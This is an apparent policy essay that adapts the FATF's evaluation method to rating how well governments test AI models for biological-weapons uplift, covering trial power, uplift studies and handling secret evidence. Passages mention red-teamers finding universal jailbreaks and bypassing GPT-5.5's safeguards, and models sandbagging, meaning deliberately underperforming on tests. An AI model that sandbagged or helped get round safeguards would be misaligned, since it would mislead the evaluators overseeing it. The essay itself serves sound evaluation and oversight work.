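Tom Keatinge, who directs the Centre for Finance and Security at the British think tank RUSI, criticises the FATF in RUSI's *What's the Point of the Financial Action Task Force Standards?* for never testing whether it achieves its objective. The FATF claims that protecting the financial system contributes to safety and security, but he doubts that the link is that simple. Governments spend heavily on proving that they comply and are effective, but the evaluations don't measure whether anyone is safer as a result. He credits the FATF with encouraging valuable laws, but observes that several countries with outstanding results remain central to global money laundering.

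The text of the Methodology largely supports him. Several of its descriptions of an effective system include a benefit to society. Under outcome 8, crime becomes unprofitable, and under outcome 9, the fear of detection deters people from financing terrorism. But no core issue under either outcome requires assessors to check whether these benefits have occurred. Under outcome 9, they judge how well the authorities identify, prosecute and punish terrorist financiers, whether they use other measures when a conviction is impractical, and whether they use what they learn in their wider counter-terrorism work. A country could do all of this well while more and more money reached terrorists.

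Figures on official activity are hard to interpret without knowing how much crime there is. Suppose a country confiscates €50 million one year and €100 million five years later. If its criminals earned €1 billion in both years, the share confiscated doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. If their earnings tripled to €3 billion, the share fell to about 3 per cent. Nobody can measure criminal earnings precisely enough to tell which happened. Activity can even fall because a policy is working. If strict controls drive launderers abroad, prosecutors will have fewer cases, and the country may appear inactive.

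The FATF is aware of some of this, and warns assessors that high output does not always help to achieve an outcome. Under outcome 10 it also suggests evidence close to what Keatinge wants, such as intelligence that terrorist organisations are finding it hard to raise money in the country. But this example is optional, and few governments are likely to have such intelligence that they can share with foreign assessors.

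### How well governments understand their own risks

Outcome 1 should be easier for outsiders to check, because many governments publish their risk assessments. Joras Ferwerda, an economist at Utrecht University, and Peter Reuter, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, tested for the World Bank whether eight of these assessments showed the basic understanding that the FATF requires. The countries were Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a summary by the consultancy Comsure, *Learning from Eight Advanced Countries' National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (2022).

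*National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (Ferwerda and Reuter, 2022) found serious problems in all eight governments' assessments. The governments had very different ideas of what they were assessing, analysed it in different ways and produced different kinds of document. The trade journal Money Laundering Bulletin covered the study under the headline "National risk assessments almost worthless, says World Bank study", reporting that the assessments were neither comparable nor based on sound methods.

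If governments mean different things by risk, an assessor who compares their risk ratings will learn little about which country has the bigger problem. Suppose one government rates its casinos high-risk because a lot of criminal money passes through them, and another does so because its casinos have no supervisor, whether or not criminals use them. The first has reason to send in the police, the second to appoint a supervisor.

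The FATF bears some responsibility for this. Ferwerda and Reuter's earlier paper on Italy and Switzerland, *Learning from money laundering national risk assessments* (2019), noted that governments had little guidance on how to carry out an assessment. The FATF's standard is also loose enough to let countries choose a weak method. The Basel Institute on Governance's *National money laundering and terrorist financing risk assessments* describes more basic faults that are common. Some assessments cover only a few industries, or leave out people such as lawyers, estate agents and car dealers who could say how criminals spend their money. Data are often lacking, and the results do not always reach the people who need them.

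It is hard to tell whether the FATF's assessors had noticed the same faults. Italy and Singapore, two of the eight, both received a rating of substantial on outcome 1 in the current round in 2026. These ratings seem much more favorable than the World Bank study's findings, but the evaluations came about four years later, and both governments may have improved their assessments by then. The FATF's report on the United States, due in December, will allow another comparison, though with the same difficulty.

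The two exercises were likely to disagree. The FATF's assessors do consider whether the process was rigorous, but they have to cover the whole system in a few weeks and are instructed to keep to high-level questions. Ferwerda and Reuter could spend their time on whether the methods were sound, but they worked from published documents, while assessors can also question the officials who wrote them. A government may leave a good deal out of those documents to keep it from launderers, and in that case the assessors' more generous view would be better informed.

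Outcome 1 also covers more than the quality of the written risk assessment. A government with a badly designed assessment could still have experienced investigators who know where the dirty money goes and agencies that cooperate well, so it could fairly be rated substantial overall. Because the FATF combines all six core issues in one rating, readers can tell whether this happened only from the text of the report.

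### What the FATF can say in reply

The FATF can judge some results without knowing how much crime there is. If a government names cocaine trafficking as its main source of dirty money, assessors can check whether it prosecutes people who launder cocaine money. They can also take a hundred reports of suspicious transactions and count how many the authorities read, how many led to an investigation, and how many of those investigations reached a court. If the authorities read almost none, the reports are very unlikely to be reducing crime, but even if they read and used most of them, crime may not have fallen. Low ratings therefore deserve more trust than high ones, much as Righetti argued that a model's failure on a test of dangerous knowledge can be more informative than a pass.

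Assessors could also look for signs in the criminal market, such as the commission that professional launderers charge, which police sometimes learn from informants or intercepted messages. If launderers used to keep 5 per cent of the money and now demand 15, their work has probably become riskier or more difficult. This evidence would be patchy, and higher demand for laundering could also raise commissions. Still, commissions come closer to measuring an effect on criminals than a count of prosecutions does.

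A second reply is that a separate effectiveness rating, even an imperfect one, exposes laws that nobody uses. On technical compliance alone, Pakistan in 2022 would have looked like one of the best-defended countries in the world, and Belgium like one that had solved most of its problems through ten years of reform. The effectiveness ratings prevented both mistakes, though they may not show how much crime either country stopped.

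The FATF has also changed what happens after a poor rating. In the current round, assessors write "key recommended actions" for outcomes rated moderate or low, normally no more than two or three for each. These should be specific and measurable and have a deadline, but leave the country some choice about how to carry them out, so assessors should not, for example, demand the prosecution of a particular person. The FATF (2025) gives countries three years to act on them. Belgium, with nine moderate ratings, could have up to 27 actions under the normal limit, and has until about the end of 2028.

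Specific actions are easier to check than a general instruction to improve supervision, but they could make the problem of counting activity worse. A country told to inspect more estate agents can do so, report the number and satisfy the FATF without catching anyone. The FATF tries to avoid this by telling assessors to recommend actions aimed at results. The shorter cycle should also help the FATF find mistakes sooner. If a country completes its actions and is still rated moderate at its next evaluation, the assessors probably recommended the wrong things.

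## Scoring whether a country's uplift testing works

An AI regime that copied the FATF's effectiveness rating would need to define its own outcomes and describe the evidence that assessors should ask for under each. The five outcomes below are illustrations that no body has adopted. They use the FATF's four grades, from high to low.

1. Coverage: the testing body knows which models matter.
2. Timing: it tests them early enough for the results to be useful.
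3. Detection: its tests would reveal dangerous uplift if a model provided it.
4. Conclusions: what it tells ministers matches its evidence.
5. Decisions: its findings change what the government or the developers do.

| Outcome | Evidence for a high rating | Evidence for a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A dated register of models, including foreign and open-weight ones, with few gaps when assessors compare it with public rankings | Staff learn about new models from the news, or the register covers only domestic companies |
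| Timing | A log showing that quick tests finish before release and that slower trials run on a regular schedule | Most results arrive after developers have replaced the model |
| Detection | The tests have caught uplift that outsiders deliberately planted | Every result is reassuring, and nobody has checked whether the tests could give any other |
| Conclusions | Reports give the size of the effect, the uncertainty and what the test could have missed | Summaries turn "no significant uplift" into "safe" |
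| Decisions | Dated records link findings to a fix, a delay or a new safeguard | Nobody answers the testing body's reports |

Coverage is fairly easy to check. Assessors could take the twenty most capable models of the past year from a public ranking and ask when the testing body first recorded each one. The total number of tests matters less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated over 30 models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but an assessor would also want to know which important models it missed.

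Timing depends on the kind of test. In reflections published by METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial with novices proposes thorough trials about twice a year, with quicker tests on each model in between. A rigorous trial can take many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Developers launched four new frontier models during the researcher's trial.

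A testing body that kept to this schedule could earn a high rating for models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the testing body would need results before the model is released.

### Why detection is the hardest outcome to rate

Assessors can check the other four outcomes mainly against records, such as a register, a log or a minister's reply. Detection concerns what the tests would have shown if a model had been dangerous, and there may never have been such a model. A testing body that finds no uplift may write the same report whether the model is harmless or the test is too weak to detect the danger, so assessors can tell which is true only by examining the test itself.

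*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest laboratory trial of uplift published at the time. Active Site, an American non-profit, ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants then had eight weeks in a laboratory without human guidance.

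The trial's three core tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each person was in. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

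The other results were a little more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. With AI, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent without it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success, although the estimated probability that AI helped was about 86 per cent.

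### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices can complete a task without AI and 10 per cent can with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

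The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from the target of 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect.

A trial of 153 people has about 77 in each group. At that size, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points, so it must reach about 8.3 points to count as significant. The real difference in this example is only 5 points, so the trial would find a significant difference about 22 per cent of the time. Otherwise, researchers would report "no significant uplift" despite a real doubling.

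Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and raises the chance of detection in this example to about one in three. They calculated that the trial had 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 per cent to detect a tripling. They had expected much higher success rates, of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks were harder than they expected, and they say the trial was underpowered. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, also criticises the trial as underpowered.

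The required size depends heavily on how rare success is and how large a change the testers want to catch. These figures use the same formula:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

The trial was therefore large enough to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, the example the researcher writing for METR gives of a result that would matter for policy, but it could not reliably detect a doubling from a low starting rate. Whether a doubling is dangerous depends partly on how many people try. If twenty people attempted the task, doubling the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent would raise the average number of successes from one to two. Testers therefore have to decide what size of effect they are looking for before they can judge whether a trial is big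 enough, and the draft requirements would make them do so by requiring a written threshold.

Larger trials are expensive but affordable. This trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost about $10.7 million, slightly more than the American testing centre's reported annual allocation. The real figure would be lower because, according to METR, most of the costs are fixed. METR's researcher thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

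### Newer models and newer trials

The trial used the leading models of mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see what those models had told them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND carried out the work together.

The reanalysis focused on DNA assembly, which begins with choosing fragments, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which suggested that laboratory skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 per cent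 (12 of 29).

Rodriguez and colleagues blame part of this on bad advice, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, though this isn't certain, because people who get the right advice may still fail at the lab work. But an assessor in late 2026 should give little credit to a testing body that relies on the 2025 result to call current models safe.

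Newer evidence from trials with people is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the AI company Reflection ran with 20 novices before releasing its model Beam. The trial compared how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped them plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. It involved no laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, that one outlier distorted it and that the trial covered only one pathogen, but still concludes that neither model offers "material" uplift to novices.

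This conclusion goes further than the evidence. If the trial had counted successes in two groups of ten, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was as large as 10 per cent success in one group and 60 per cent in the other. A comparison between two models also can't show that neither is dangerous, because two models that both help a great deal would look alike. At best, it can show that Beam adds little to what people can already get. A government testing body that reasoned this way would deserve a poor rating on conclusions.

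Small trials are common. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies since 2023 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). One study had 15 teams and another had 30 experts, and neither found significant uplift. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. As of November 2026, no published laboratory trial with novices appears to have used 2026 models.

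### What the cheaper tests can show

Most testing bodies will rely mainly on quicker methods, and assessors need to know what each can establish.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether the model has the knowledge | Whether a novice can use the answers |
| Automated agents | Whether the model can do computer-based steps by itself | Physical work in a laboratory |
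| Expert red-teaming | Whether a skilled attacker can get past the safeguards | Whether a novice could do the same |
| Trials with written tasks | Whether people plan better with the model | Whether their plans would work |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people do better at the bench | Modest effects, and the abilities of newer models |

Question sets could rule out danger when models scored far below experts, but the leading models no longer score that low. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult troubleshooting questions. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The gap between the novices and the models working alone suggests that novices draw out only part of what a model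 knows, though those models may have been newer than the ones the novices used.

Computer-based trials have found much larger effects than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The effect was large enough to show with only 57 novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws on this study and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* to suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. A testing body that studies only novices could therefore miss the people most likely to gain.

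The British government's testers have results on both sides. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI to write a plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with the internet group, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate.

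AISI also reports that in its internal studies, novices using AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this work, and assessors would need the details to judge whether the studies really disagree.

Tests of AI agents give a different kind of evidence because no person takes part. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at some laboratory-automation tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. If an agent can do a step alone, a novice no longer needs the skill to ask for it correctly. But a high score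 on interpreting data doesn't show that a beginner could run the experiment that produced the data.

Expert red-teaming mostly tests safeguards. AISI says it has found a "universal jailbreak" in every system it has tested, meaning a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Finding one took its experts ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. These results help show how well a company protects its model, but they measure uplift only if the answers would help someone.

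Every method also depends on the model performing at its best. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform on a test when told to, which researchers call sandbagging. It had found no model doing so unprompted during its tests, but it expects sandbagging to become harder to detect as models improve.

### Guidance on designing and reporting trials

Assessors will want a published standard for good testing, and one is starting to form. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, contains only preliminary advice on studies with people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together perform, along with the uplift ratio and its confidence interval. It also recommends running the studies with government institutes where possible.

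*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is the most detailed, with 33 guidelines under five principles. The principles concern whether the trial measures the right ability, whether access to AI caused the difference, which people and settings the result applies to, whether the statistics support the conclusion, and whether outsiders can check the work. Several guidelines deal with problems specific to AI. For example, researchers should use the same version of the model throughout and make sure the group without AI isn't secretly using it.

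The 2025 trial does fairly well by this standard. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, published their code and blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four people in that group later reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The trial did less well on keeping the model fixed, because the team added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. This was reasonable, since a real novice would also switch to a better model, but it makes the result harder to attribute to any one model.

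The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new claims that AI causes an effect, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. This would cause trouble in weapons testing because it reduces false discoveries but makes real effects easier to miss. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent with 80 per cent power, each group would need about 730 people instead of 430. For a government worried about weapons, missing real uplift is probably a worse mistake than a false alarm. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, and assessors should concentrate on those. If the interval includes an effect that meets the country's own threshold for danger, the trial has not ruled out dangerous uplift.

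*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, disputes that power is the right aim. It argues that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies because regulators do not yet use them to make a single yes-or-no decision, and that the studies should describe how AI changes the way people work. That is a fair point about current practice, and the reanalysis of the 2025 trial shows how much researchers can learn from transcripts. But the draft requirements would oblige an official to act when a model crosses a threshold, which is a yes-or-no decision, so a country under that rule would need statistical results as well as descriptions.

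Testers could also show directly that a trial can detect uplift by adding a third group that gets help from a human expert, like the pastry chef in the soufflé example. If the expert's group does clearly better than the internet group, the trial can detect help of that size. If it does no better, the trial is probably too small or the task too hard, and a finding of no uplift from AI would mean very little.

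### Cases in which a government's findings changed something

Governments have published little about what happens to their findings. AISI said in 2025 that it had mostly shared its results inside government and with companies. In the best-documented cases, government testers found weaknesses and a developer then fixed them.

In 2025 the American testing centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre found two new vulnerabilities that in some conditions would have let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The centre's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The link between finding and action is unusually clear, although the weakness concerned computer security, not weapons.

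The British work in the same year came closer. Between May and August, AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails and access to internal monitoring systems. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to change the product, its policy enforcement and how it trained its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.

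Digital Today describes a later British test of GPT-5.5 in which testers needed about six hours to get around the safeguards, after which the model answered every malicious prompt they had prepared. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem prevented the final check that it worked. An assessor should count the patch in Britain's favour and the missing check against Britain.

In all three cases the findings changed a safeguard, but as of November 2026 no published case appears to show a government's uplift test delaying or cancelling a release. Perhaps no model has yet warranted it, or governments lack the power or the will. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing responsive. Assessors would want to see dated messages between the government and the developer, and some sign that the developer would not have found the problem anyway.

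A country whose models are all harmless would have no findings to act on, so its assessors could run a drill instead. They could hand officials an invented test result that crosses the threshold, then see who responds, how quickly and with what legal power.

### Rating a fictional country

Marenia is an invented country of 12 million people with one AI developer of its own. Its testing body has 40 staff and keeps a register of 24 models, which it updates every month. The register left out two open-weight models that Marenian universities had used for half a year. In the past year the body tested 18 of the 24 models. It tested the domestic developer's two models before release, nine foreign models within two weeks of release and seven more one to three months after release. Foreign developers do not give it early access.

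The testing body ran question sets and agent tests on all 18, and outside biologists red-teamed six. It also ran one laboratory trial with 120 novices and a ten-month-old model. Three of the 60 people in the internet group completed the task, compared with four of the 60 who also had AI. The full report gave the uplift ratio as 1.3, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.7, and warned that the trial was small. The two-page summary for ministers said only that the trial had found no significant uplift and that the risk was low.

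The red team found a way to bypass the domestic developer's safeguards. The developer fixed the flaw in three days, and the testing body confirmed the fix. An agent test also showed that one open-weight model had crossed Marenia's written threshold for biological weapons. The testing body told the health ministry, which had not replied four months later.

| Outcome | Likely rating | Main reason |
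|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Substantial | A good register with two gaps that matter |
| Timing | Moderate | Only two tests came before release, and six models went untested |
| Detection | Moderate or low | Varied methods, but little proof that they would catch uplift at the bench |
| Conclusions | Moderate | The full report is sound, but the summary for ministers is misleading |
| Decisions | Moderate or substantial | One quick fix, and one serious warning without a reply |

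Two fair assessors could disagree about detection. One might rate it moderate because Marenia uses several methods, brings in outside biologists, and has twice found real problems through its tests. The other might rate it low. With 60 people per group, the trial had 80 per cent power only to detect a rise in the success rate from 5 per cent to about 22 per cent or more. The red team's discovery concerned safeguards, and the agent test covered only work on a computer. There is no evidence that Marenia would notice a model that doubled beginners' chance of success in a laboratory.

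During the evaluation, assessors could get some evidence on whether the testing works. Outsiders could give the testing body a model they had secretly trained to underperform on biology questions and see whether the staff noticed. A testing body in another country could also run its own tests on the same six models the biologists red-teamed, and the assessors could compare the results. Adding a group with a human expert to the laboratory trial would be the most direct check, but it would take months, so assessors might have to recommend it as an action to complete before the next evaluation.

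They could also differ on decisions. An assessor who gives most weight to the domestic developer's model, perhaps because most Marenians use it, could rate the system substantial. Another would point out that a model crossed the country's own threshold and nobody appears to have acted. The health ministry's internal files could settle this quickly, because they might show that the ministry warned hospitals and tightened checks on DNA suppliers without answering the letter. If the files showed no action, even a moderate rating would be too high.

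## Carrying out the evaluation: assessors, evidence and secrecy

Two fair assessors could disagree about Marenia partly because neither had seen the health ministry's files. The FATF's Procedures reduce such gaps by setting out who hands over what, and when. The FATF (2022) has amended them several times, including in June 2026. The timings here come from the October 2024 text (FATF, 2024), under which the country and the Secretariat, the FATF's permanent staff, must agree a timeline at least 18 months before the Plenary discusses the report. Regional bodies build on the same core steps under the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023). GIABA (2026), the West African body, revised its version in January 2026.

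### From the first submission to the draft report

An evaluation takes about 60 weeks between the country's first submission and the Plenary, and the visit takes up only about three of them. The right-hand column below illustrates how each step could work for uplift testing.

| When | FATF evaluation | Evaluation of uplift testing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months before the visit | The country reports changes to its laws and explains its risks | It sends its law on access to models, its threshold and its national AI weapons-risk assessment |
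| 6 months before | Assessors propose which areas to examine most closely | They name the models and weapons that concern them most |
| 5 months before | Assessors send a first draft on the laws | They say whether the access power covers unreleased models |
| 4 months before | The country sends evidence on the eleven outcomes | It sends its register of models, test logs and trial reports |
| 2 months before | Assessors send initial findings and questions | They ask for the files behind particular results |
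| The visit, usually 13 to 16 working days | Assessors meet officials and firms and agree preliminary ratings | They meet testers, developers and ministries, and read secret files |
| 5 weeks after | The country gets a first draft report and has four weeks to reply | The testing body checks it for mistakes and dangerous details |
| 13 weeks after | The country and three outside reviewers get a second draft | One reviewer also checks the secret evidence |
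| 20 weeks after | Assessors and country meet for a day and a half | They try to settle what the evidence shows |
| 23 weeks after | All members get the draft | They get a version without secrets |

The country first presents its own view of its risks to the assessors, within about two weeks of its first submission, and they compare it with outside sources. The two sides should agree on the areas of focus if they can, but the assessors decide. Marenia would probably want them to concentrate on its domestic developer, where its record is good. They could reply that a warning about an open-weight model has gone unanswered for four months and deserves more of their time.

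The FATF also asks other governments about their experience of working with the country, good and bad, and lets the country respond. Assessors in an AI version could ask other testing bodies whether Marenia shared its results or acted when they warned it about a model. Their answers would be especially useful because Marenia does not control them.

To judge a country's laws, assessors mark each criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. They normally re-examine a Recommendation only if the country's rules or the FATF's standard have changed since the last evaluation. An AI version could save time in the same way, since a statute that creates a testing body will rarely change.

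Assessors count only results that exist by the end of the visit. A country that learned six months before the visit that assessors would look closely at biology could not run an uplift trial as large as the 2025 one in time, so it would have to start before it knew their priorities.

During the visit, assessors spend nine or ten days in meetings and two or three drafting. They can ask to meet firms without government officials if they think an official's presence would make people less frank. An AI version could use the same rule to talk to developers without the testing body, and to junior testers without their managers. A tester might admit in private that nobody had time to check whether a model was performing at its best.

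After the visit, the assessors must explain in writing how they used the country's information and what they left out. Three outside reviewers comment on the second draft but cannot change it. Two normally come from the FATF and one from another assessing body, and none may come from an assessor's country. The country sees all the reviewers' comments, and the assessors must answer the substantive ones. The draft then goes to the Plenary, which can still change the ratings.

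### The burden of proof and poor records

Suppose two countries each inspected 50 estate agents last year. One has 50 dated reports. In the other, inspectors gave warnings in person and wrote nothing down. The second country may have done equally good work, but it has to prove this and has little evidence. Assessors could still question the inspectors and some of the estate agents, which might raise its rating somewhat, though a few interviews can't establish what happened in all 50 offices.

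The country being assessed must show that its system works. This is harsh, but if assessors had to prove that the system failed, a government could protect its rating by keeping no records or losing its files. Assessors have no power to search a ministry, and they have about two weeks to meet everyone. Stalling doesn't protect a government much either. If a country misses its deadlines, the FATF's president may write to its minister, and the FATF may postpone the report and say so publicly. If postponement isn't feasible, the assessors finish the report with the information they have.

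Relying on documentary evidence mainly disadvantages small and poor countries. In a small country, the head of the police and the head of the financial intelligence unit may settle a case over lunch, and that may work better than a committee that keeps minutes. A low rating can therefore mean that the system does not work, in which case the country needs investigators, or that nobody documented it, in which case it may only need a filing system.

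A testing body would do better to keep transcripts of a model helping novices with biology than to delete them, though a cautious official might have good reason to do so because they may contain dangerous advice. It could store them on a computer with no network connection and record who opened them. Rodriguez and colleagues could explain the disappointing results of the 2025 trial only because the conversations and notebooks still existed. A testing body that destroyed such material could not learn from it or show an assessor that its conclusions were sound.

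Because the FATF puts the burden of proof on the government being assessed, a government that hides its evidence risks the same rating as one that has none. If assessors had to give governments the benefit of the doubt, classifying everything would be an easy way to get a good rating. Some governments would still accept a low rating rather than show foreigners how they test for weapons risks, so an AI regime would need ways for governments to show their evidence safely.

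### Showing secret work to outsiders

The files may be sensitive for several reasons. A government's threshold for biological weapons may rely on classified intelligence about what other states can do. An unreleased model is a commercial secret. A working method of getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer fixes the flaw, and a detailed laboratory protocol may stay dangerous permanently.

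The FATF's own rules for protecting confidential material are fairly simple. Assessors and reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement before they see any of it. They may use it only for the evaluation, and may share it outside the process only if the country, the FATF and, where relevant, whoever produced the document agree. The country must secure the meeting rooms against listening devices. It may give assessors redacted documents, and its intelligence services can be among the agencies they meet.

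These rules are a useful start for AI, especially the right of a document's originator to refuse its release. A developer that lends a testing body an unreleased model will want that right too. But signing a confidentiality agreement doesn't show that someone can be trusted with a weapons protocol. The FATF also wants reviewers to have all the key supporting documents, and it sends the draft report to every member six weeks before the Plenary, but an AI version could not circulate its evidence so widely.

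It could combine several ways of showing evidence, each of which hides something different.

| Method | What assessors can see | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted files | Dates, methods, numbers of participants and most results | The test items, and whatever else the country blacked out |
| A reading room | Complete files, which assessors cannot copy or remove | Files the country leaves out, and problems that take weeks of analysis to find |
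| Cleared assessors | Classified results and the intelligence behind a threshold | Material that another government or a developer refuses to share |
| Interviews | How staff work, and where they disagree | Whether their account is accurate |

Redaction is the easiest method for governments to accept. It would be enough for most of the evidence on coverage, timing and decisions. For example, an assessor can see from a redacted letter that the testing body warned the health ministry in March. Redaction works badly for evidence on detection, because assessors need to know whether the test items were any good. The country also chooses what to black out, so it could hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones.

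A reading room helps if the assessors choose what to read. Suppose a testing body has 400 biology questions, and a biologist on the team picks 40 at random. If 40 of the 400 official answers are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 1 per cent. If eight are wrong, it is about 43 per cent. The sample would therefore expose a badly made test but might miss a few mistakes, which matters less because eight wrong answers in 400 would barely change a model's score.

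Assessors with security clearance could see more, but a government is likely to clear only citizens of countries it trusts. A team of only a country's allies would see the most evidence, but outsiders would find its conclusions the least convincing. One compromise is to clear two assessors from different countries and let them tell their colleagues only whether the secret evidence supports the public conclusion. This departs from the FATF's practice, in which all the assessors contribute to every part of the report. One of the outside reviewers should see the same files so that someone can check the two assessors' judgement.

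Assessors could mostly manage without direct access to the models, because they rate the government's testing. But they need to know that the testing body had the model it claims to have tested, in the right version and without safeguards. Access logs and letters from the developer could show this. Assessors could also choose test questions and watch the staff run them, seeing only the scores. This would show that the test works as described, but not whether better prompting would have revealed more of the model's capabilities.

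The published report could give away secrets. If it described a way around a model's safeguards that a testing body had overlooked, readers could learn the method. A country should be able to have such details moved to a confidential annex, but if it alone decided what was dangerous, it could also hide its failures there. The cleared reviewer could settle disputes, and the rating and a general reason for it would always stay in the public text.

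If the country still refuses to show its evidence, the report could say "not demonstrated" instead of "low", so that readers can tell secrecy from incompetence. Both ratings should have the same consequences, or governments with bad results would have an incentive to claim that their evidence is secret.

### Finding people who can judge

A FATF team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. They come mainly from member governments and must complete a short training course and stay involved for about 14 months. In October 2026, a five-day workshop in Manila produced more than 40 new assessors, according to *Latest News* from the APG, the FATF's regional partner for Asia and the Pacific.

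The FATF discusses two or three reports at each of its three yearly Plenaries, so it needs roughly 30 to 54 assessors a year and another 18 to 27 reviewers. Every member must supply a minimum share, and those that still fall short when the round ends in June 2031 will have to pay a charge that reflects the value of the people they didn't send.

An AI version would need fewer assessors. If each of the testing network's ten founding members were evaluated once every three years by a team of six, the network would need about 20 assessors a year, or two from each member. But there are also far fewer qualified people to choose from, and losing two senior people for several months of work would be noticeable at a testing body with 40 staff. Charging governments that send nobody would help less than it does at the FATF, because evaluators take time to gain experience, even when there is money to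 hire them.

The people with the right skills work mainly for the testing bodies, the developers, non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, and some universities and government laboratories. Not everyone on the team needs to be an AI specialist. It could include a lawyer, an official who has handled warnings between ministries, a biologist with laboratory experience, a computer-security expert, a statistician and someone who has tested frontier models. The statistician could come from medicine, where regulators have judged randomised trials for decades. The model tester would be the hardest to find, but only someone with that experience is likely to notice that a testing body used weak prompts or gave a model too little time.

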